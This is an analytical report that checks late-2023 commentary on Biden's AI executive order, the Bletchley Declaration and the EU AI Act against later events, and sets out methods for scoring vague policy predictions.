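# How well 2023 commentary predicted the durability of AI safety commitments

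## The three commitments of late 2023 and what it means for one to last

In the last ten weeks of 2023, governments made three large public commitments on AI safety. US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. On 1 November, at a summit in England, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration. On 9 December, negotiators for the EU's governments and the European Parliament reached a political agreement on the AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024. Commentators and forecasters predicted at the time what the three would achieve and how long they would last, and by December 2026 enough has happened to check those predictions.

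In this report, "commitment" covers all three and means a public undertaking by a government or group of governments. It may be binding, like a law, or non-binding, like a declaration. The difference matters for prediction because a commitment's legal form largely determines who can undo it.

### Executive Order 14110

An executive order is a US president's directive to federal agencies. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities in the 2023 order. The actions covered eight policy areas, including safety and security, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI.

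Section 4.2 of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) contained the most demanding requirements for AI companies. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large, widely applicable model that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. The company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how it guarded them. It also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

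Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that capacity, running at full speed, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations. The rule applied mostly to models that did not exist yet. Harris and Jaikaran noted in April 2024 that the training threshold exceeded most models then in use, and cited an estimate that put OpenAI's GPT-4 just under it.

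The executive order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, James Lewis, Emily Benson and Michael Frank pointed out that executive orders have the force of law but reach only as far as the authority Congress has already granted. They called this one "a kind of workplan as much as a rule", and most of it did consist of tasks with deadlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidelines for safe development and red-teaming. The Energy Department had the same time to plan tools for checking whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Commerce Department had only to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models.

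Some of the order's tasks depended on earlier ones. A report on labelling AI-generated content was due in June 2024, guidance 180 days after the report, and instructions to agencies 180 days after the guidance. Harris and Jaikaran put that last date at 21 June 2025, five months after the next presidential inauguration. It was therefore clear in 2023 that part of the order depended on the outcome of the 2024 election.

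The order's closing provisions left it weak in ways that could affect how long it lasted. Everything in it depended on Congress providing the money, and it created no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government, so an outsider could not sue under the order if an agency missed a deadline.

The Congressional Research Service explains in *Executive Orders* that a president may amend or revoke any earlier order, whoever issued it. According to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*, Congress can also pass a law overriding an order that rests on powers Congress delegated, as the reporting duty did. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it, according to a note in the U.S. Code, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

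### The Bletchley Declaration

The UK government convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and both the United States and China joined its declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) covers "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The countries agree that such models have "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They are most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

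In the rest of the text, the countries state intentions. They "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks. They say they will build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, develop policies at home and support an international network of safety research. They expect to keep holding summits, and in the closing line they look forward to another meeting in 2024, the only date they set for anything.

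The declaration sets no deadline, budget or penalty, and its wording gives countries wide discretion. They will act "as appropriate", and they recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. For the declaration to have any effect, each government had to choose to do something, and some government had to host the next meeting. The UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) already named the next hosts. South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France would hold the next in-person one a year later. The same press release promised "an enduring legacy". This was one of the earliest predictions about how long the declaration would matter, and it came from the party with the most reason to be hopeful.

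No one can cancel the declaration for everybody, but any government can stop acting on it without permission or an announcement. Countries can also join later, as New Zealand did in October 2024. Later summits in the series took on other aims and drew a different set of signatories.

A second document from Bletchley is easy to confuse with the declaration. On 2 November, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met ten AI companies and produced the chair's statement, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). Forecasts that governments would test companies' models mainly concern that statement, while forecasts about the summits or about countries continuing to agree on catastrophic risk concern the declaration.

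### The EU AI Act

In December 2023 there was a deal on the EU AI Act, but it was not yet law. Reuters reporters Mukherjee, Coulter and Foo wrote in *What's next for the EU AI Act?* that the only public disclosure so far was a press release with broad points of agreement. European Sources Online lists several formal steps that followed: the Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024, the Council (the member states' governments) endorsed it on 21 May, the two signed it on 13 June, and it was published on 12 July.

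In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety law. Its rules get stricter as uses get more dangerous, and it bans the most dangerous ones. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists eight original bans, including those on social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

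High-risk AI systems are the tier below the bans. They either are part of a product that safety law already covers, such as a medical device, a lift or a toy (Annex I of the Act), or serve a listed sensitive purpose, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit (Annex III). Their providers must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, arrange human oversight, and meet accuracy and security standards. Lighter transparency rules require chatbots to be recognisable as machines and deepfakes to be labelled.

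General-purpose AI models have their own chapter in the Act. These models, such as large language models, can be used for many tasks, and in 2023 most people called them foundation models. Smuha notes that the first draft in 2021 did not cover them and that the EU added them after ChatGPT launched. Their developers must document the model, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, test it against attack, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The largest fines under the Act are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

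These duties did not begin together. Article 113, as first enacted, staggered them over three years from the Act's entry into force:

| Date | What was to start applying |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose AI models; governance; most penalties; rules for the bodies that assess high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2026 | Nearly everything else, including high-risk duties for Annex III uses, transparency duties, and fines for general-purpose model providers |
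| 2 August 2027 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

Commentators in December 2023 had a slightly different schedule. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* gave delays of six months for the bans, twelve months for general-purpose models and two years for the rest, and did not mention a third year for regulated products. For scoring old forecasts, Article 113 is the better choice of original timetable because it was the first version with legal force, but a forecaster who wrote in December 2023 should not lose marks for omitting the extra year.

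Many institutions had to do their part before the Act could work as designed. Every member state had to designate authorities to supervise it. The Commission had to set up an AI Office to oversee general-purpose models. European standards bodies had to turn the high-risk requirements into technical standards, because a company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply.

Amending the Act is slower than revoking an order, because the Commission must propose the change and the Parliament and the Council must both adopt it. The original text did allow for revision, since Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list of bans and Annex III every year and to deliver a wider review by August 2029, proposing amendments if needed. Before that wider review was due, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of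 the Council* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and by 12 months for Annex I products.

### Who can end each one

| Commitment | Legal form | Who can end it | How many must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Presidential directive to agencies, with the force of law within powers Congress has granted | The president in office; Congress, by passing a law | One, if the president does it |
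| Bletchley Declaration | Non-binding joint statement | Nobody for the whole group; each government for itself | One for each departure; none for neglect |
| EU AI Act | Binding EU regulation | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Three institutions |

The last column is more useful for predicting how a commitment is likely to fail than whether it will. A commitment that one signature can revoke can end suddenly and completely, and the election calendar gives a likely date. Three institutions will seldom agree to scrap a law they spent three years negotiating, but they may well agree to soften or delay it. A declaration can fade without anyone deciding to end it.

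The column also leaves out how many parties must cooperate for the commitment to work at all. The AI Act depends on many, including national governments and standards committees that no single authority can hurry, so it is hard to repeal but can easily fall behind schedule. The order required action from dozens of agencies, but its definition of "agency" excluded the independent regulators, and the rest answered to the president who had signed it. That helped the order work only while he was in office.

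### Durability and decay

Durability is how far a commitment's provisions are still in force and carried out, on the original schedule, at a stated date. The definition is about provisions because an order with a hundred tasks can keep some and lose others. It needs a stated date because "the AI Act will hold" could be right for 2025 and wrong for 2026. Decay is any loss of durability, and it takes five forms:

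- **Revocation** is the formal cancellation of a measure by someone with the power to cancel it.
- **Postponement** is a legal change that moves the date on which a duty applies and leaves the duty in place.
- **Narrowing** is a legal change that keeps the measure but reduces what it covers or demands. Striking a use from Annex III would be an example.
- **Non-implementation** is a failure to carry out a duty that still stands and has fallen due, as when an agency never writes the guidelines an order asked for.
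- **Drift** is a change in what a commitment means in practice while its text stays the same. A series of safety summits that turned into trade fairs would have drifted, even if no country ever disowned the founding declaration.

Revocation, postponement and narrowing are easy to check because each leaves a dated legal document. Non-implementation takes more research. Drift is the hardest to check, because two careful people can read the same summit communiqué and disagree about whether the purpose has changed.

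The AI Act's technical standards show how a measure can be in force without being carried out. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce the standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed both that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The Act was fully in force throughout those months, and legislators had not yet changed its high-risk rules. A forecaster who predicted in 2023 that the law would "still be on the books" in late 2025 was right, even though companies did not yet have the standards they needed to prepare.

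Actions taken under an order can also outlast it. Three days after revoking Order 14110, Trump signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) that told officials to review all policies, regulations and other actions taken under the revoked one. If the revocation had automatically cancelled those actions, there would have been nothing to review.

One-off tasks complicate the scoring a little. The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how banks should manage AI-related cybersecurity risks. Once such a report is out, the task stays complete even if the order is later revoked. Companies' duty to report large training runs was ongoing, so it could lapse at any time. A score that combines the two kinds of commitment will make an order look more or less durable than it was, depending on the mix.

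Saying that a commitment decayed does not imply that the change was bad. A president who revokes a predecessor's order may be keeping a promise to voters, and a legislature that postpones a duty may be trying to save it. The EU's lawmakers attributed the 2026 amendment to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities, and said they did not mean to lower the level of protection. People who thought a measure misguided from the start will welcome its end. When Biden signed the order, Microsoft's president Brad Smith called it a "critical step forward", while the trade group NetChoice dismissed it as a "red tape wishlist". They would judge its revocation very differently, but both would have to record the same date for it.

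## How to turn commentary into predictions that can be scored

Policy commentators seldom give a probability or a deadline. They write that a measure "can be revoked" or may matter "for years to come", so a scorer has to decide whether they made a prediction and what it was. Those decisions can affect the result as much as the commentators' skill does. The scorer should therefore make them according to set rules, in a fixed order, before looking up the outcome.

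### Choosing what to read

A window of 30 October to 31 December 2023 covers all three commitments and closes before the US election year begins. Anyone writing in the summer of 2024 knew far more about who might be president in 2025, so scoring them together with 2023 writers would reward people for writing late. Later items can stay in the file if they are flagged. The window works less well for the AI Act because it leaves only three weeks after the deal of 9 December, and everyone who wrote earlier was discussing a bill whose terms negotiators had not settled.

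Web pages also change after publication. Just Security, a law and security site, first published its expert panel *Experts React* (2023) on 6 November and later added an undated entry marked "New". That entry mentions that executive orders can be reversed, so the number of entries counted as making this point depends on whether it is included.

It is better to choose the venues first and then read everything in them than to find predictions by memory or keyword search. People remember the predictions that came true, and searching 2023 articles for "executive order" and "revoked" returns only the writers who raised the subject. Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues chose venues first for the 2008 US election in *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*. They listed the most widely read columnists and the most frequent guests on three Sunday talk shows, drew names at random, and then drew 20 columns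 at random for each columnist. Their sample had 26 people, some of whom had made only six testable predictions in 16 months.

Expert panels are a convenient substitute for a random sample. An editor chose the contributors within days of the signing, before anyone knew how the order would end, and the panel includes both those who saw its weak points and those who missed them. The sample is narrow, with many Washington policy people, and each contributor wrote a few paragraphs, usually about a specialty.

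### From a remark to a dated event

The scorer then rewrites each remark as an event that two people could check independently, with a written rule for deciding whether it happened. Forecasters call this rule the resolution criteria. For example, "The order won't outlive Biden's presidency" might become "a president formally revokes Executive Order 14110 by 31 December 2025, according to the Federal Register".

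Commentators rarely gave a deadline for their predictions, so the scorer has to choose one, and hindsight can bias that choice. Everyone who expected revocation was wrong if the deadline is 31 December 2024, but right if it is three weeks later, just after Trump revoked the order. Scorers can avoid picking a deadline that favours a particular result by using the same ones for every remark, such as the last day of 2024, 2025 and 2026. They can also ask whether they would code the sentence the same way if the order were still in force.

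A second coder provides a further check. Donaldson and colleagues had two analysts code each person separately, then agree on a final list and drop whatever they could not test. Anyone who uses a language model as the second coder should first compare its readings with people's, because *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) documents differences in how models and humans interpret expressions of probability.

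Forecasts about the order often depended on the 2024 election, and the scorer should record that condition separately. For example, "If a Republican wins, the order is finished" counts only if a Republican wins. Donaldson and colleagues dropped every forecast whose condition was not met. Among the remaining forecasts, conditional ones were still moderately more likely to be wrong than unconditional ones.

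### What readers hear in "could" and "likely"

Writing that an executive order "will be revoked" is a forecast, but writing that it "can be revoked" only describes a power. Every executive order in force in 2023 could be revoked, so pointing this out earns no credit for foresight. Readers still confuse the two claims. In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) gave people data on products such as laptop batteries that last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People wrote that the batteries "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but "can" last 3.5, using "can" for the unlikely extreme. Yet people who read "can" statements thought they described something probable. A 2023 remark that a president "can" revoke the order is therefore easy to misread as saying that revocation was likely, especially once a president has revoked it.

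Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board that approved it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues, their figures ran from 20% to 80%, although all had agreed to the wording. He later proposed a scale on which "probable" and "likely" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. He treated "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms for "possible", a word he wanted to reserve for events to which the writer could not assign odds.

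Two surveys, about sixty years apart, support that division. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers in the 1960s. He counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. Kucharski describes the newer survey, an online quiz, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) calculated the spread of the quiz's 5,174 sets of answers.

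| Wording | Wark's analysts: most common answer | Share within ten points of it | Kucharski's quiz: median | Middle 80% of quiz answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "could" / "could happen" | 50% | 60% | 40% | 15–60% |
| "likely" | 70% | 83% | 75% | 60–85% |
| "will" / "will happen" | 100% | 91% | 100% | 91–100% |

The quiz participants were mostly native English speakers and well educated, which is also a fair description of the people who read think-tank panels.

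The average probabilities people assign to the stronger words vary little between studies. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* pools earlier research and puts "very likely" at 85%, while a review of health studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found 84%. Individuals still differ, and interpretations depend on the subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, perhaps because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to them. Official definitions also differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–100% for the UN's climate panel and 60–90% for NATO, while US intelligence agencies use 55–80%.

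Printing a numerical probability beside a word such as "likely" makes a prediction's meaning clearer. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. With words alone, the readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Putting the official figures in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%. A link to a table of definitions raised it to only 39%, and fewer than half of the people offered the link clicked it. The commentators of 2023 didn't give figures, so a scorer has to work with a range of possible meanings.

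### The Brier score

When a forecast does come with a number, as on forecasting platforms, the usual measure is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts, and lower is better. In the notation of *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025):

B = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

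A hypothetical forecaster in December 2023 gave a 70% chance that a president would revoke the order by the end of 2025, 80% that a second AI summit would take place in 2024, and 90% that the AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III uses would apply from 2 August 2026. The first two events happened and the third did not. The scores are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, for an average of 0.31. Saying 50% every time would have scored better, at 0.25, even though two of the three forecasts were good, because squaring gives a confident miss a lot of weight.

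Suppose a commentator wrote only that a president "could" revoke the order. If the scorer reads "could" as 30%, the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, much worse than a coin toss. If the scorer reads it as 70%, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, which is very good. If the order had survived, the two scores would have been swapped. The difference between the scores comes entirely from how the scorer reads "could".

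"Likely" is easier to score than "could happen". Most quiz participants took "likely" to mean 60% to 85%, so a correct "likely" gets a Brier score between 0.16 and 0.02, which is always better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. They took "could happen" to mean 15% to 60%, so a correct "could happen" scores between 0.72 and 0.16, which may be worse or better than 0.25. A workable rule is to give a word a Brier score only if its whole usual range lies on one side of 50%, and to report that score as a range. Under this rule, "could", "can", "may" and "might" are not scored.

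A forecast's score also depends on whether the forecast is conditional. Suppose someone thought the 2024 election was a toss-up, gave a Republican president a 90% chance of revoking the order, and saw no chance that a Democrat would. Her overall probability of revocation was then 45%. Her conditional forecast scores 0.01 and her overall forecast scores 0.30. Both scores are legitimate, but the first tests only her view of Republican presidents, while the second also tests her view of the election.

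### Four marks instead of one

Someone who predicted that the courts would strike down the order was right that it would end early and wrong about how. One overall mark hides that, so each forecast gets up to four:

- **Direction**: whether the commitment would keep or lose durability.
- **Mechanism**: which form the decay would take, such as revocation or postponement, and who would cause it.
- **Timing**: when it would happen.
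- **Extent**: how much of the commitment it would affect.

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If the commentator made no claim, the scorer leaves the mark blank and excludes it from the average. The scorer should also publish the number of blanks, because a commentator with one correct mark and three blanks would have a perfect average based on a single claim.

Predictions can be partly right, so extent should be scored separately. The State of AI Report, an annual survey that grades its own predictions, counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. Its success rate is 48% if partial hits earn nothing and 57% if they earn half a point. Timing can also be partly wrong. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares a published scenario of rapid AI progress with events, and finds that the measurable quantities moved at about 65%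 of the predicted pace. Scoring the predictions only as "wrong" would have omitted that these quantities moved in the predicted direction.

Donaldson and colleagues scored each person by adding a point for each correct prediction, subtracting one for each error, and giving hedges zero. The score didn't account for difficulty, and several people reached the top group partly by predicting the obvious. Others repeated the same prediction many times. Senator Lindsey Graham got 27 of 41 predictions wrong, in part by finding new ways to say that John McCain would win. Nearly all forecasts about Biden's order similarly depended on one election, so twenty correct predictions that it would be revoked would be much closer to one success than to twenty.

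### The Atlantic Council panel, entry by entry

*Experts react*, from the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, has eleven contributors and is short enough to code in full. The council published it between the signing of the order and the Bletchley summit later that week, well inside the window. The table gives the remark in each entry that comes closest to a prediction about the order's future.

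| Contributor | Closest remark | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Graham Brookie | The order is an "opening salvo", not meant to be final | No forecast |
| Lloyd Whitman | Actions needed to give it teeth "can be revoked by a future administration" | Possibility: revocation |
| Rose Jackson | Expects echoes of it in the Bletchley commitments | Forecast about the summit, none about survival |
| Trisha Ray | A planned security memorandum "could serve as an important signal" | Possibility, none about survival |
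| Newton Campbell | It "will likely encounter some hurdles and court challenges" | Forecast: litigation |
| Frances Burwell | It will take time to learn whether standards and government purchasing are enough | No forecast |
| Maia Hamin | Its testing provisions "could be a path" to checks before release | Possibility, none about survival |
| Rachel Gillum | Enforcement will be feasible only if agencies are equipped for it | Conditional, with no odds on the condition |
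| Ramayya Krishnan | The US will become the leader in trustworthy AI | Forecast of an effect, too vague to check |
| Steven Tiell | It is "vaporware" that "likely never will" exist as presented | Forecast: non-implementation |
| Carole House | Implementation will likely be difficult; the vision "can guide" efforts "for years to come" | Forecast: difficulties. Possibility: lasting influence |

Only Whitman mentions revocation, and he doesn't predict it. He says that the rule-making and other administrative action the order would need can be revoked, but he doesn't say this of the order itself. He gets no credit for foresight, though he pointed readers to the right risk.

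House wrote only that Biden's vision "can guide" efforts "for years to come", so her claim should be left blank, even though it looks like a bad miss in hindsight because the order lasted 448 days. Whitman also wrote "can", and anyone who counts his claim as a hit must count hers as a miss, so the consistent course is to leave his blank too. House did make a real forecast when she said implementation would be difficult, but that would fit almost any large government programme.

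Tiell made the boldest forecast, and it shows why direction, mechanism, timing and extent need separate marks. He was right on direction, since the order did not last. He provisionally gets 0 for mechanism because he expected the order never to materialise, but by January 2025 agencies had done enough under it for Trump to order a review of their actions. Evidence that they had left most of the work undone would change that mark. Timing is blank because he named no date. Extent is blank because he added "at least in the form it was presented", and few orders turn out exactly as presented.

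The Brier score depends just as much on how the scorer words the event. If "likely" means 60% to 85%, Tiell scores from 0.16 to 0.02 when the event is "the order loses durability by the end of 2025" and it happens. He scores from 0.36 to 0.72 when the event is "agencies never put the order into practice" and it doesn't happen.

Campbell's forecast is easier to settle. It came true if anyone filed a lawsuit challenging the order before it was revoked, whatever the merits of the legal arguments.

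### What silence is worth

Ten of the eleven contributors said nothing about a later president undoing the order. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, another think-tank panel from the same week, 13 of the 14 contributors didn't mention the possibility either. The exception, Tom Wheeler, warned that the next president could overturn the order "with the stroke of a pen". Just Security's panel had four original contributors. One of them, Paul Barrett, called the order's instructions "vulnerable to reversal by a successor", and Bishop Garrison made the same point in the undated addition.

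| Panel | Contributors | Mention reversal | Predict reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Brookings | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Just Security, original entries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Just Security, later addition | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 4 | 0 |

These counts come from reading every entry. A keyword search could have missed Garrison's, which reads "Executive orders can be reserved", evidently a typo for "reversed". The counts also give context for the best quotation, since an article written in 2025 could present Wheeler's "stroke of a pen" as prophecy without mentioning that it was one entry in 14.

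The experts who stayed silent may have thought the point too obvious to make. All four who raised it did so in passing, without argument, as if readers would accept it at once, and Garrison added that others had already "rightfully pointed out" the weakness of relying on an executive order. Many of the silent contributors also asked Congress to legislate, which suggests that they knew an order had limits.

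But they mostly named other limits. Burwell contrasted the order with the EU's fines, and Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings panel wanted new powers for agencies. If everyone had the next president in mind, they should have made some allowance for 2025 when they wrote about later years, and they seldom did. Krishnan predicted American leadership with no such caveat. Darrell West, also at Brookings, devoted much of his entry to the 2024 elections and the fake videos that might distort them, but did not mention that the same elections could end the order. That looks more like an oversight than something he took for granted.

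Limited space and differing subjects also partly explain why 26 contributors didn't mention reversal. Aaron Klein wrote for Brookings about financial regulators, and Justin Hendrix gave Just Security a few sentences and a link to a longer analysis elsewhere. A better test would be to read what these 26 published in other places during the same two months. If their longer pieces mention reversal, they knew about it and left it out of the panels for space. If not, they probably weren't thinking about it. Based on the panels alone, the most likely explanation is that most of them knew the rule but few treated it as a risk.

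The answer doesn't affect the scoring. An entry that doesn't mention the risk gets a blank on all four marks, because treating silence as a forecast of survival would attribute to 26 people a prediction they never made. The silence did matter to readers at the time. Someone who read all three panels in full would have found the risk mentioned in four of the 30 entries, none of which estimated how large it was.

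## The executive order: what was predicted and how it ended

Outside the three expert panels, commentators in late 2023 made more specific remarks about what would happen to Biden's order. Most of them come down to five claims:

- A new president could cancel it.
- The courts would strike at its use of the Defense Production Act.
- It would grow into heavy regulation.
- Congress would reinforce it.
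- Support at the top of government would get it carried out.

Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, so the first claim, as worded here, looks right and most of the others look wrong. The original statements would be judged differently, because several of the people linked to these claims wrote something weaker, and one wrote nearly the opposite.

### A new president could cancel it

Two days after Biden signed the order, Wolfe (2023) wrote in *Safety First*, a newsletter from the libertarian magazine Reason, that executive orders are "always vulnerable" to a new president. MIT Technology Review made the same point in an article excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Three things to know about the White House's executive order on AI*, adding that orders lack the legitimacy of a law passed by Congress. Robert Brunner of the University of Illinois dated the risk to January 2025, when the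 winner of the next election would take office.

Brunner's remark is more useful than the other two because it gives a date, which lets readers prepare and lets a scorer check the timing. Naming the date took no special knowledge of AI policy, though, since the Constitution fixes the date of the inauguration.

None of the three gave odds. Estimating them required the chance that the other party would win the election and the chance that its president would then revoke this particular order. The second was less obvious than it looks now, because Biden had left in place Trump's 2019 AI order, which told agencies to prioritise research and development. *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, an Associated Press report, says the 2019 order was "still on the books" in January 2025 (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025). By early November 2023 that order had already survived one change of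 party, which gave some reason to think Biden's might too.

### The courts and the Defense Production Act

The order's reporting duty for AI companies rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 after the Korean War broke out. *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains why this was contentious. The Act's powers are for "national defense", which Congress has defined broadly enough to include homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. It was an open question whether the Act also lets a president make a company disclose its training plans and test results. The firm expected this question to attract attention in the following months.

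John Villasenor, one of the Brookings panellists, called the order a "problematic expansion" of a law that Congress had written to help the country produce goods for its security. Biden was using that law to set up a regulatory framework for large AI models. Villasenor also worried that a government database showing who held the weights of powerful models, how they protected them and where the largest computing clusters were would give foreign spies a list of targets. He didn't say that anyone would sue or that a court would agree with him.

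Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force and Army, came closer to a forecast. In the TIME article *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), he called the disclosure rule "very aggressive" and said developers could challenge it, but probably wouldn't, because almost all the companies it could cover were already working with the government voluntarily. He expected more legal trouble if the government used the Act to take action against the developer of an unsafe model.

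People disagreed about whether the government had that further power. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Henshall that the government could use the Act to block a model's release or even order its deletion. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, another think tank, said it was "totally unclear" what would follow if a company reported that its model had failed a safety test. The order explicitly required only disclosure, so the companies had less to fight about than one would expect from the scale of the legal argument.

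No court struck the duty down. O'Brien and Parvini describe it as a major part of the order that remained until Trump rescinded the order. They mention no pending lawsuit, and neither does the law firm Wiley in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), though Wiley would have had good reason to tell its clients about one. Blanchard's reasoning also held up. TIME reported in July 2024 that most leading AI companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul that May to share safety-testing information with governments voluntarily. Companies that had promised to share this information had little to gain from suing over a duty to do so.

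Villasenor made no prediction, and Blanchard's was apparently right, so it would be a mistake to score either as a miss for predicting a court defeat. Newton Campbell of the Atlantic Council panel wrote that the order would likely meet court challenges, and he was probably wrong.

### "Death by a thousand cuts"

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, published *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage* on the day of the signing. He warned of a "death by a thousand cuts" for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had already written a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and the order encouraged other agencies to use it. Thierer feared that they would gradually turn such guidance into "a sort of back-door regulatory regime", which would be easier if Congress did nothing.

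Thierer described two other routes to regulation. The order encouraged the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to pay more attention to AI, and he considered the commission's leadership hostile to technology companies. The government could also regulate through its purchasing, since companies that want federal contracts have to accept its conditions.

The blogger Zvi went through the order's full text, nearly 20,000 words, in *On the Executive Order* and found much less to fear. He wrote that it "mostly demands a lot of reports", most of them from one part of government to another. A company training a model above the computing threshold had to say so and describe its safety precautions, but could then do what it wanted. Zvi agreed with Thierer that the reports could lead to regulation later, but they disagreed, mainly about how likely that was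 to go badly.

Agencies did produce some binding rules. By July 2024, according to Defense One (2024), the order had led to a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes to AI systems, and to guidance on agencies' own use of AI in sensitive areas such as government benefits. O'Brien and Parvini explain that under this guidance an agency had to show that its AI tools weren't harming the public or stop using them. In October 2024 the White House budget office added requirements for agencies buying AI, which came closest to what Thierer described. These would have affected suppliers, but they were far less restrictive than the "many layers of bureaucratic permission slips" that he imagined developers would need before launching a product.

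Heavy regulation hadn't arrived by January 2025, but that is weak evidence against Thierer because he described a gradual process. Converting voluntary guidance into binding rules could easily take five years, and Trump revoked the order after fifteen months, too soon to test the prediction. Thierer also wrote of a "risk" and of what "could" happen, so under the scoring rules he made no forecast here.

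His article didn't mention that a later president might cancel the order. The following July, after the Republican Party promised to cancel it, he called the promise an "unsurprising backlash" to making AI policy by decree, according to R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. If the backlash was unsurprising, he could have warned his readers nine months earlier, when the prediction would have been useful.

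### Congress would reinforce it

Toner told Henshall that the order was "putting the ball in Congress's court". She wanted legislators to strengthen measures that the White House could attempt only in a tentative first version, and to address problems beyond the president's reach, such as much of law enforcement's use of AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said on the day of the signing that he and the president agreed that legislation was needed. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, also quotes him calling AI "about the hardest thing I've attempted to undertake legislatively".

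Neither of them predicted that Congress would act. People who want a law say that Congress must pass one, and a careless coder can easily record that as a prediction that it will. Schumer's remark about the difficulty, if anything, suggested that it might not.

The people who did forecast what Congress would do were pessimistic. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, told MIT Technology Review that Congress was so polarised that it was "very unlikely" to produce meaningful AI legislation in the near future. The magazine also wrote that legislation looked unlikely in the short term. Thierer also thought it unlikely, in the article in which he worried about what agencies would do without legislation.

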